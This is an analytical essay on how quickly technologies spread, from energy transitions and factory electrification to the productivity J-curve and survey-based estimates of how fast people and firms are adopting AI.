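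Technologies spread faster in countries that adopt them later. Grubler and colleagues show this for 13 energy technologies, whose turnover times were longest in the first group of countries and shorter in each later one. Late starters buy a design that others have already debugged and made cheaper. They also tend to stop at a lower level of adoption. Finland and Sweden, which took up mobile phones early, had reached 1.2 to 1.3 phones per person when the United States and Japan were at about 0.85. Japan's growth in car ownership took only a few decades after 1950, but by the 1990s the country had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the 1930s. A short turnover time can therefore mean only that growth stopped early.

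War can shorten a technology's formative phase. Jet aircraft, nuclear power and catalytic cracking in oil refineries all got through this phase unusually fast. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their patents and know-how. There are few other recorded examples of governments speeding up a technology's early development.

### Upfront cost and profit

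Two economists measured how money affects the spread of industrial innovations. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in a 1968 book, and Stephen Davies studied 22 in a 1979 book. According to Grubler and colleagues, turnover times in the two samples ranged from 2 years, for the tin can in American brewing, to 52 years, for an electric humidity gauge in British textile mills. The investment required and the profit expected, with an adjustment for the industry, explained most of this range. Innovations that needed less investment and promised more profit spread faster.

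In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed. Halving the installation cost would therefore speed up adoption slightly more than doubling the profitability. Indonesia went further and gave the stoves away. Both studies look only at innovations that firms did adopt, so they share the bias towards successes that Rogers warned of.

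Energy systems do badly on upfront cost because they need a lot of spending on equipment and buildings for each unit of output. *Grand Designs* (Grubler, 2012) reports that a steam engine cost about $12,000 per kilowatt around 1760 and a little under $3,000 at the start of the twentieth century, in 2003 money. Buildings, refineries, railways and electricity grids also stay in use for several decades or even a century, and owners rarely scrap them early. Grubler's main exception is mobile phones and other information technology, which people often replace while the old device still works.

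High prices didn't stop the first buyers of steam engines. Mine owners needed to pump water in places with no river to turn a wheel, and horses couldn't supply enough power. Grubler summarizes this early stage as "attractiveness beats cheap, at least initially". Steam had to become cheap only to win over people who already had a workable alternative.

### What users got from electric light

Grubler and colleagues use electric lighting as their example of a fast transition driven by benefit to the user. They write that 80% of lighting in the United States went from gas and kerosene to electricity within 25 years. Earlier changes in British lighting, to whale oil and to gas made from coal, took 75 to 126 years.

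Terzi and Fouquet (2023), in *The Green Industrial Revolution*, explain why people first bought electric light. In the 1880s it cost about as much as candlelight and many times as much as gaslight. But gas lamps heated crowded theatres and used up oxygen, while electric lamps came on at the flick of a switch, had no smell and needed little cleaning. Theatres, restaurants and rich households paid more for these advantages, which kept the industry going while engineers improved the lamps and brought down the price. Terzi and Fouquet find that in most of the 14 major energy transitions of the last thousand years, people first bought the new source because it offered something better or different. In all 14, the service had to become cheaper before most people switched.

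The 25-year American figure may overstate how quickly electric lighting spread. Grubler and colleagues measure lumen-hours, the total amount of light people used, and homes with electricity probably used far more light than homes with a kerosene lamp. Electricity's share of all light could therefore pass 80% while many homes were still without it. By Terzi and Fouquet's figures, it took until 1960, about eighty years after the first installations, for nearly all the energy Britain used for lighting to be electric. Some of the gap between the two countries arises because the American count stops at 80%. If that count started at 1%, the same logistic curve would reach 99% after about 38 years, which is still less than half the British time. The 25 years is also shorter than the fastest change in a single sector in *Historical energy transitions*, which took thirty years.

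The poorest British homes got gas lighting only about eighty years after its introduction, partly because pipes were expensive to install. Gas companies then connected these homes because they feared losing customers to electricity. Competition from a new technology can therefore speed up the spread of the old one, which delays the switch to the new one.

### Small units and large plants

Wilson and colleagues suggest that unit size also helps explain why some transitions were faster. They call technologies granular if manufacturers can make many small, cheap, identical units, like solar panels or e-bikes, and lumpy if each unit is a large, expensive project, like a nuclear plant. In their sample, technologies with cheaper units went from 1% to 50% of the market faster.

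Technologies that cost less per unit tend to spread faster, but the relationship is loose. Unit cost explains only about 22% of the variation in speed, and the comparison leaves out many other factors, including profitability. Unit cost is a much better predictor of two possible reasons for slowness, explaining about 80% of the variation in how long equipment lasts and 77% of the variation in how many parts it has. Cheaper devices tend to wear out sooner, so their owners choose replacements more often. They also tend to have fewer parts, which makes them easier to redesign.

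Small units also get cheaper faster, because their manufacturers get many more chances to repeat and improve a process than builders of large plants do. Electricity from new solar plants became 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and battery packs became 86% cheaper between 2013 and 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Engineers usually measure such declines with a learning rate, the percentage fall in cost each time total capacity doubles. Nuclear power has a negative learning rate in Wilson and colleagues' data, meaning that plants became more expensive as builders gained experience. Among 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants tended to overrun their budgets by more, while larger solar and wind farms tended to overrun by less.

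Solar's output is now growing on a scale nuclear power never matched. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time makes about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so the 636 terawatt-hours that solar added in 2025 equal the output of about 80 reactors. On the same assumption, all 56 French reactors would make about 440. But France had only about 55 million people, so over fifteen years its programme added roughly 500 kilowatt-hours of yearly output per person each year, while solar added about 80 per person worldwide in 2025. The French government could choose one design, finance it and place the orders itself, which made a technology built in large units spread very quickly in one country.

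Small units have limits. Large numbers of solar panels or car chargers need a grid that can handle them, and nobody has a small substitute for a long-haul aircraft or a steelworks. Wilson and colleagues point out that replacing small devices quickly may leave the larger system around them unchanged.

Falling costs can change a technology's prospects within a few years. In 2016 Grubler and colleagues compared Indonesia's free stoves with electric cars in California, where a Tesla was expensive and chargers were scarce. Electric cars then rose from under 5% of new car sales worldwide in 2020 to 22% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The cars already on the road will take much longer to replace, but upfront cost was no longer the obstacle it had been. In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels (2016) had replied to critics by urging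 researchers to study how diffusion speeds up as costs fall and technology improves. *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) takes it as given that several such transitions are now accelerating.

### A checklist of causes

The causes make a list of questions that a forecaster can put to any technology.

| Question | Signs of a fast transition | Signs of a slow one |
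|---|---|---|
| What else has to change? | It fits existing networks, as diesel locomotives did | It needs new networks, laws and organisations, as railways did |
| Have others already made it work? | Buyers get a proven design, as in Indonesia | The first users are still experimenting, as with early steam engines |
| How large is the market? | One country or one use | Many uses across the world, as with coal |
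| What does each adopter pay at the start? | Little, or someone else pays | A large sum, as for a power station |
| How profitable is it to adopt? | Large and early returns, probably including the tin can | Small, late or uncertain returns |
| What does the user gain? | Something the old technology couldn't do, as with electric light | Mostly benefits to other people, such as lower carbon emissions |
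| How big is a unit, and how long does the old equipment last? | Small, standard units that replace short-lived ones | Custom-built plants that replace long-lived ones |
| Who has to agree? | One authority, or each user separately | Many parties who must act together |

Upfront cost and profitability have the best statistical support, although only for decisions by firms. Networks probably matter most for a grand transition, but the figures behind this come mainly from the railways of two countries. Nobody has measured all eight causes together, so they can't be combined to estimate how many years a transition will take.

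The answers can differ between uses of the same technology, so it makes sense to go through the list separately for each use. A household could install electric light one room at a time and benefit that evening, but a factory owner who bought an electric motor had to make many other changes too.

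## Why did factories take decades to gain from electricity?

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine reconstructed what happened in between from engineers' reports of the time. The economic historian Paul David used the same episode in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and many people now use it to explain why AI's gains may come late.

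### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

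Factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor, leaving the shafts, belts and rows of machines in place. In some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. The power could now come from a distant waterfall, and a small factory could often buy electricity for less than it cost to run a small steam engine.

In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working, and could run a short shaft in any direction. A wheel company in Connecticut built a factory with six wings in 1897, which would have been very awkward with a single line of shafts. Group drive typically cut coal use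 by 20 to 25%, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest savings lowered total cost by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could use the space that the belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers, though those manufacturers were probably the most satisfied ones. Unit drive was expensive at first. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

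Nobody collected national figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine had to infer when unit drive became common. Machine tool makers had only begun to adapt their products to unit drive by 1904, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many jobs in 1926. Motor and engine capacity per unit of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were installing a motor for every machine.

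### The jump in the 1920s

Devine's figures for manufacturing put the spread of electric motors beside productivity. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
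| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

A logistic curve through electric motors' shares of factory power capacity in 1899 and 1929 has a turnover time of about 31 years. Output per hour grew by 12 to 15% in each of the three decades before 1919 and by 72% in the decade after. Electric motors already made up more than half of capacity before this acceleration began.

Economists often prefer total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that it grew by 0.2% a year in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something most factories had in common.

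### Why owners waited

David's main explanation, which Pethokoukis quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), is that it didn't pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power. Suppose a steam-powered mill spends $100 on wages, cotton and coal for each bale of cloth. A new electric mill would spend $85, plus $22 a bale to cover the cost of the building and motors. The owner of the old mill keeps it, because $100 is less than $107. Someone with no mill builds an electric one, because a new steam mill would cost as much to build and bring the total to $122 a bale. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as old mills wear out or new ones open.

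Rising wages can change that calculation quickly. David and Wright report that industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, after war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. If the electric mill's $15 advantage came entirely from needing less labour, a 60% rise in wages would increase it to $24. Scrapping the old mill would then pay, provided that building costs had not risen too.

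Electricity also became cheaper. Factories generated 64% of the power for their motors in 1909, but by 1919 they bought 57% of it from utilities. Utilities' prices had fallen substantially in real terms since about 1914 as larger power stations and regional networks came into use. David thought a shortage of know-how also mattered, because each kind of factory needed its own design and it took time to train enough architects and electrical engineers. Detroit's electric utility announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

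Most of the gain from unit drive required a new layout and often a new building. The roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so architects could design light, single-storey factories where materials moved in a line. Firms built many of these factories in the investment boom of the 1920s.

Records from individual factories support parts of this account. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that didn't. Mills that ran entirely on electricity had much higher output per worker than those that combined it with steam or water, although that comparison doesn't account for other differences between them. Steam-powered mills switched more readily than water-powered ones, whose owners had probably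 sunk more money into their old source of power.

### Earlier gains near cheap power

The most serious challenge to David's account concerns timing. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American industries by county from 1890 to 1940. It compared the productivity gap between industries that used a lot of energy and those that used little in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant with the same gap elsewhere. Energy-intensive industries near the plants had gained an extra 4% in productivity by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. When the researchers ignored location, as most earlier work had done, the gains didn't appear until 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that factories with cheap power reorganised within about ten years.

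The 1900 result is less secure than the 1920 one because it relies on a map of power plants in 1912, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When the analysis includes only the 44 plants already running in 1900, the results are much noisier and the gains are clear only by 1920. Those gains still came before the national jump, which weakens the idea that reorganisation has to take a generation. The finding is a reason to expect shorter delays for AI, because most firms can already buy access to a capable model cheaply and so resemble the factories near hydropower.

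Electricity may also explain less of the 1920s growth in manufacturing productivity than David thought. The electric share of capacity rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If each newly electrified factory gained 10%, as in North Carolina, electrification would have raised output per hour by about 2.5%, but output per hour actually rose by 72%. David and others have attributed between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth to electricity. Electricity could have contributed that much only if factories that already had electric motors gained a lot by moving to unit drive. Gains of 20 to 30%, like those Crocker described, would account for between a third and a half of the rise if most factories made them in the same ten years, which is a generous assumption.

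David and Wright partly credit higher wages, which led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. The economist Richard Langlois, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), instead credits America's willingness to let new firms and methods destroy old ones.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and in Japan it reached 4.3% in the 1920s, about double the rate before and after. David and Wright see electrification as a factor in both countries, as in the United States. But Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use in five countries' factories and found no general productivity gain. Cheap power and new factory layouts seem to have made large gains possible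 but not certain.

### Did computers follow the same path?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that computers were roughly where electric motors had been in 1900. He tested this in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). In 18 years, computers had gone from providing 0.5% of the services that firms got from their equipment to providing 38%, while electric motors took 25 years to make the same rise in factory power. He thought this was the wrong comparison, because the computer figures allow for improvements in quality and the motor figures don't. When he counted only the motors that drove tools on the factory floor, their share had grown by 26% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as the share for computers.

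However, David also described a difference that his analogy tends to obscure, which is that personal computers in the 1980s replaced machines designed to do a single task, such as word processing, more efficiently. Office workers got better-looking documents and many new things to do, but the structure of their work changed very little. Firms often used an expensive computer as a simple terminal for the mainframe, much as some factories bought a motor and kept the shafts.

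The gains from computers eventually came, but they didn't last. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Productivity growth in manufacturing averaged 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. The 1920s gains also reached nearly every industry, whereas the economist Arnold Harberger found that those of the 1970s and 1980s appeared in scattered industries and firms. David was right to predict a delayed gain from computers, but anyone who expected it to match the gain from electrification would have overestimated it.

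### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this history into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend heavily on redesigning its work and training its staff. This spending creates lasting value, but accountants and national statisticians mostly treat it as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising. Later it is too high, because the statistics count the benefits but not the investment that produced them.

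Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of output a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3, if the redesign works | Year 3, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on normal production | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded output | $10m | $9m | $11.5m | $10m |
| Unrecorded redesign work, at cost | 0 | $1m | 0 | 0 |
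| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 | $100,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 15% above its starting level. If statisticians counted the redesign as investment, recorded productivity would not fall, because the firm still produces $10 million of value in years 1 and 2. The later gain would also be smaller. The redesign cost $2 million, and if such an asset has to earn 25% a year to cover its cost and its gradual loss of value, $500,000 of the extra $1.5 million is a return on the redesign. That leaves a true improvement of 10%.

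Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, which is far too little to account for the slowdown after 2004.

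The history of electricity fits the curve only loosely. Output per hour never fell in Devine's figures. Output per unit of capital did fall until 1919, but the fall began before 1889, when factories had almost no electric motors, so electrification can't have started it. Total factor productivity fits best. Its growth in manufacturing slowed from about 0.7% a year before 1909 to 0.2% in the following decade, though that decade also included a world war.

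### Testing the curve on AI

The closest test so far comes from American factories. Using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021, Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured production management. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

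This evidence supports both halves of the curve, but it is weaker for the rising half. The faster growth is among early adopters that survived, so the comparison leaves out any firm that AI helped to ruin. The surveys also predate ChatGPT and cover AI built into industrial processes. A language model that a clerk can start using immediately may cause a smaller initial loss and give the firm less reason to reorganise.

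Experiments with generative AI, which produces text, code or images, have found quick gains in particular tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, cite studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive and programmers finished a task about 56% faster. They think generative AI meets the definition of a general-purpose technology, but accept that it may be no more important than earlier information technology. By 2025, these gains had not visibly raised profits in most firms.

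National productivity figures can't yet settle the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is faster growth than the 2007–2019 average but slower than during the computer boom. A modest effect from AI would be hard to detect. If people used AI for a tenth of all working hours and became 14% more productive in those hours, national output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a point a year, well within normal variation. Growth of more than 5% a year across the whole economy, as in manufacturing in the 1920s, would be obvious, and it hasn't happened.

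A J-curve could be hiding some of AI's benefits. If workers spend 1% of their hours, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, on unrecorded redesign and training, recorded output per hour is 1% lower than it would otherwise be. But this lowers the growth rate only in the year when the extra work begins. Hiding another percentage point of growth the following year would take 48 minutes a week, and the year after that 72 minutes. A J-curve could therefore plausibly hide a point of growth a year for a year or two, but not for a decade. Surveys of how people spend their working time could check this directly.

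A J-curve is hard to tell from a disappointing technology at first. In the worked example, the firm whose redesign fails has the same first two years as the firm whose redesign succeeds. Counting the redesign as investment doesn't help, because a failed $2 million project is not worth $2 million. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly get around this by using stock-market values to estimate what the hidden assets are worth, but investors can be wrong about a new technology too.

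David set out three explanations for computers' weak productivity figures in the 1980s and 1990s: poor measurement, exaggerated promises and a long transition. He favoured the third but warned that the transition was not guaranteed to succeed. Advice to wait would have proved right for electric motors in 1899, 1909 and 1919, but people could give the same advice about a useless machine, and historians would be less likely to study that case.

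A better test is to compare firms that have reorganised around AI with similar firms that have only bought it, on a date set in advance. The early adopters in the Census data were ahead by 2021, at least four years after they started. If generative AI follows the same course, firms that rebuilt their work around it in 2024 or 2025 should be clearly ahead of their rivals by about 2029, even in data that include firms that closed.

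## How fast is AI spreading, by comparable measures?

Comparing firms that have reorganised around AI with firms that have only bought it requires knowing which firms use AI, and economists don't agree even on how many do. One team estimated that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and another estimated 69% for the same period, mostly because they disagree about what to count.

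The closest equivalent of a fuel's share of energy would be AI's share of all work, which nobody publishes. Statisticians count the people and firms that use AI, and a few researchers ask how much they use it. Counting users is like counting homes with at least one electric lamp, which shows how far electricity had spread but not how much of the light it supplied.

### People who use AI

Generative AI reached about 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 within three years of ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The personal computer and the internet had reached a much smaller share at the same age. But the same report puts American use at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, which ranks the country 24th in the world.

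The lower figure comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The company starts from anonymised records of activity on its own software, then adjusts for the devices people own and for internet access. A survey can count anyone who remembers using AI, including people who use it rarely or only on a phone. Microsoft's records capture less of this use and the company has to estimate the rest, so the share of Americans who use AI regularly may well lie between the two figures.

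Microsoft's series is more useful for measuring speed because it covers most of the world and Microsoft repeats it, but it has gaps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data get a regional average, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The table adds a figure for the second quarter of 2026 from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest edition. The last column gives the turnover time (Δt) that this growth implies if everyone eventually adopts AI.

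| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Implied Δt in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17–19 |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 14–16 |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% | 18–20 |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 14–15 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | About 7 |

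The ranges depend on whether the first figure is for the middle or the end of its half-year. By mid-2026 about a billion working-age people were using AI, and their share was growing several times faster than the shares of the world's main fuels had grown. Those fuels had turnover times of 80 to 130 years.

American use was also growing much more slowly than the first years of ChatGPT would suggest. At the recent pace, going from 1% to 26% would have taken at least eleven years, but it took about two and a half. If 1% of Americans were using such tools when ChatGPT appeared, a single logistic curve fits all of these figures only if use levels off at about 34%, barely above where it is now, and it isn't levelling off. It rose by 2 points between the two halves of 2025, by 3 more by early 2026, and by 1.7 in the following quarter. A better description is a burst among people who already had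 a computer or phone and a reason to try AI, followed by slower, steadier growth among everyone else. New energy sources also shifted from exponential to roughly linear growth, but they did so at about 1% of world energy, while AI did so at about a quarter of adults.

Energy technologies usually spread faster in countries that adopt them later. AI hasn't yet, as its use is lower in the Global South than in the North and is growing more slowly there. Part of the gap comes from an older technology, internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among people online, about 32% in the North and 25% in the South use AI, which cuts the North's relative lead from 78% to 30%.

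Adoption can speed up quickly, as it did in South Korea, where the share rose by nearly 15 points in about a year. Microsoft links the first part of that rise to the release of GPT-5, which is much better at Korean than earlier models, though the evidence for this link is mostly timing. If the link is real, OpenAI advanced adoption across a whole country by several years with one improvement made for all users at once, which was not possible with steam engines.

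### Against electricity, telephones and microwaves

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares ChatGPT's spread with that of household technologies in the United States. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and telephones took about six. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the technologies that reached 70% and found that the time needed fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts that a new technology would reach 10% of homes in about 8 years, 30% in 10.5, 50% in 12 and 70% in 13. ChatGPT's weekly users equaled 10% of Americans in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

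ChatGPT's lead is large, but the historical trend is weakest for early adoption, where ChatGPT did best. Later technologies reached 70% adoption faster than earlier ones, but Epoch AI found that they didn't reach 10% any faster. Extending the 10% trend line to 2022 therefore mostly gives the average for past technologies. The fit also excludes every technology that hadn't reached 70% when the data ended in 2005, including the internet.

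Counting households makes the older technologies look faster, because a whole household counts once one member has a telephone. Other differences make ChatGPT look faster. Families had to pay for wiring before they could use electricity, while anyone online could use ChatGPT for free. Epoch AI also estimated the number of American users by assuming that Americans make up the same share of users as of website visits. That estimate is too high if Americans visit more often than other people.

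On Epoch AI's trend, a technology takes five years to go from 10% to 70% of homes. ChatGPT passed 10% in late 2024, and at the recent pace in Microsoft's figures, AI as a whole would reach 70% of working-age Americans in about 2031, six or seven years later. That would be about nine years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 13 on the trend, but AI would have gained the entire lead in its first two years.

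### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used extra questions in that survey to measure how far AI had spread inside firms. Over the same months, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The first study estimated that 18% of firms used AI, and the second estimated 69%.

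A third source is Ramp, a corporate card provider that tracks which of its customers pay AI companies. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half did by September 2026. Stanford HAI cites a McKinsey survey with a higher figure.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | The firm uses AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
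| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Workers use AI in their tasks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 23% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 41% |
| FRED Blog | A Ramp customer pays for an AI product | September 2026 | More than 50% |
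| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Stanford HAI | A surveyed organisation uses AI in some way | 2025 | 88% |

Firm size explains much of this. Nearly four-fifths of American employers have fewer than ten workers, so a count that treats every firm equally mostly measures small businesses such as shops, builders and dental practices. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, Bonney and colleagues found adoption of 50 to 60%. Weighting by employees gives the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI, which is nearly double the national figure for firms.

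Estimates of adoption also depend on who answers the survey. The share of firms where workers use AI is larger than the share where the firm itself does, so some employees must be using it on their own. Bonney and colleagues also found firms that had adopted AI in some function but reported no use by individual workers. An executive asked whether the business uses AI may count both kinds of use. Yotzov and colleagues say that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, and name sample size, representativeness, question design and respondents' incentives as likely reasons.

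The firms that use Ramp are probably keener on new software than most, as Epoch AI warns, which would raise Ramp's figure. But the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers it. Epoch AI reweighted an earlier version by industry, estimated adoption at nearly 40% in 2025, and fitted a curve that reached about 80% by 2028. If every firm eventually pays for AI, that curve implies a Δt of six to nine years.

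The employee-weighted figures are the best of these for comparison with coal or electric motors, because energy historians also weight by size. Devine's table of factory electrification counts horsepower, so a steel mill counts for far more than a workshop. Only the Census Bureau has asked the same question often enough to measure change over time.

### Two changes of wording

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. From 17 November it asked about use in "any of its business functions". A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its advertisements would probably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose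 from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the new wording.

The earlier series had already misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use by large companies falling, from around 14% in July to 12% in August. Under the new wording, AI use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

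The second change came with the survey that opened on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly called AI. The new name could lower the count, because a shop owner who uses a chatbot may not think of it as superintelligence. But the examples changed too. The old ones included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones mention generative tools for marketing, product design and coding, which may remind people of uses they had forgotten to count. Nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger, so the comparable data cover only eleven months.

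### A turnover time for firms

Those eleven months are enough for a worked example. Willison averaged six surveys at a time, and in the latest average, to early October 2026, use ranged from 21% of firms with five to nine employees to 41% of those with 250 or more. Weighting each size group by its number of American firms gives a national figure of about 23%. Bonney and colleagues give a matching figure of 18% for the start of the eleven months. Each figure covers about three months, and the midpoints of the two periods, in mid-December 2025 and late August 2026, are 0.69 years apart.

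odds at the start = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.220
odds at the end = 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.299
k = ln(0.299 / 0.220) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45 a year
Δt = 4.4 / 0.45 ≈ 10 years

That assumes that every firm eventually uses AI. If the ceiling is 60%, the same figures imply a Δt of about eight years, and if it is 30%, about four. A lower ceiling shortens the turnover time because growth stops earlier, which is also why late adopters of cars and mobile phones seemed so quick. Yotzov and colleagues' survey gives a hint about the ceiling: 69% of executives said their firms already used AI, and only 75% expected them to be using it within three years.

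Ten years is much less time than the big energy transitions took. Western European countries took 47 to 69 years to move away from coal and steam, and American factories took about 31 to move to electric motors. Ten years is close to the 12 it took for cars to replace horses and for diesel locomotives to replace steam ones, and in both cases one machine replaced another on an existing network.

The estimate is sensitive to errors of even one point in each figure, however. If the true figures were 17% and 24%, Δt would be seven years, and if they were 19% and 22%, it would be more than sixteen. Errors of that size are easy to imagine. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes the national figure as hovering between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and anyone looking only at those months might have concluded that adoption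 had stalled. A short series also can't show a seasonal pattern, and this one comes from the part of the curve where curves with different ceilings look almost alike.

Two rough checks give similar answers. Under the old wording, 3 to 5% of firms in every size group used AI in late 2023. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. Going from 4% to 9% in about a year and a half implies a Δt of roughly eight years, or between six and eleven given the uncertainty in the starting share. The second check uses firms' plans from the winter of 2025–26, which put adoption at 22% within six months. This implies a Δt of about nine years. Adoption had reached about 23% by late summer.

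All three estimates come from the same survey, so they share its faults. But they cover two different questions and three years, and they show no sign that adoption by firms has sped up as models have improved. Large firms are adopting AI faster, with a Δt of about six years since early 2026. They are also the most likely to have the staff and money for reorganisation.

### How much of the work AI does

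The Census counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI at least once in two weeks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Among firms whose workers used AI themselves, 65% said those workers used it for three or fewer kinds of task, mainly writing, analysing documents and searching for information. About two-thirds of firms said AI helped people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. Firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better, though this could be because successful firms have more money to experiment.

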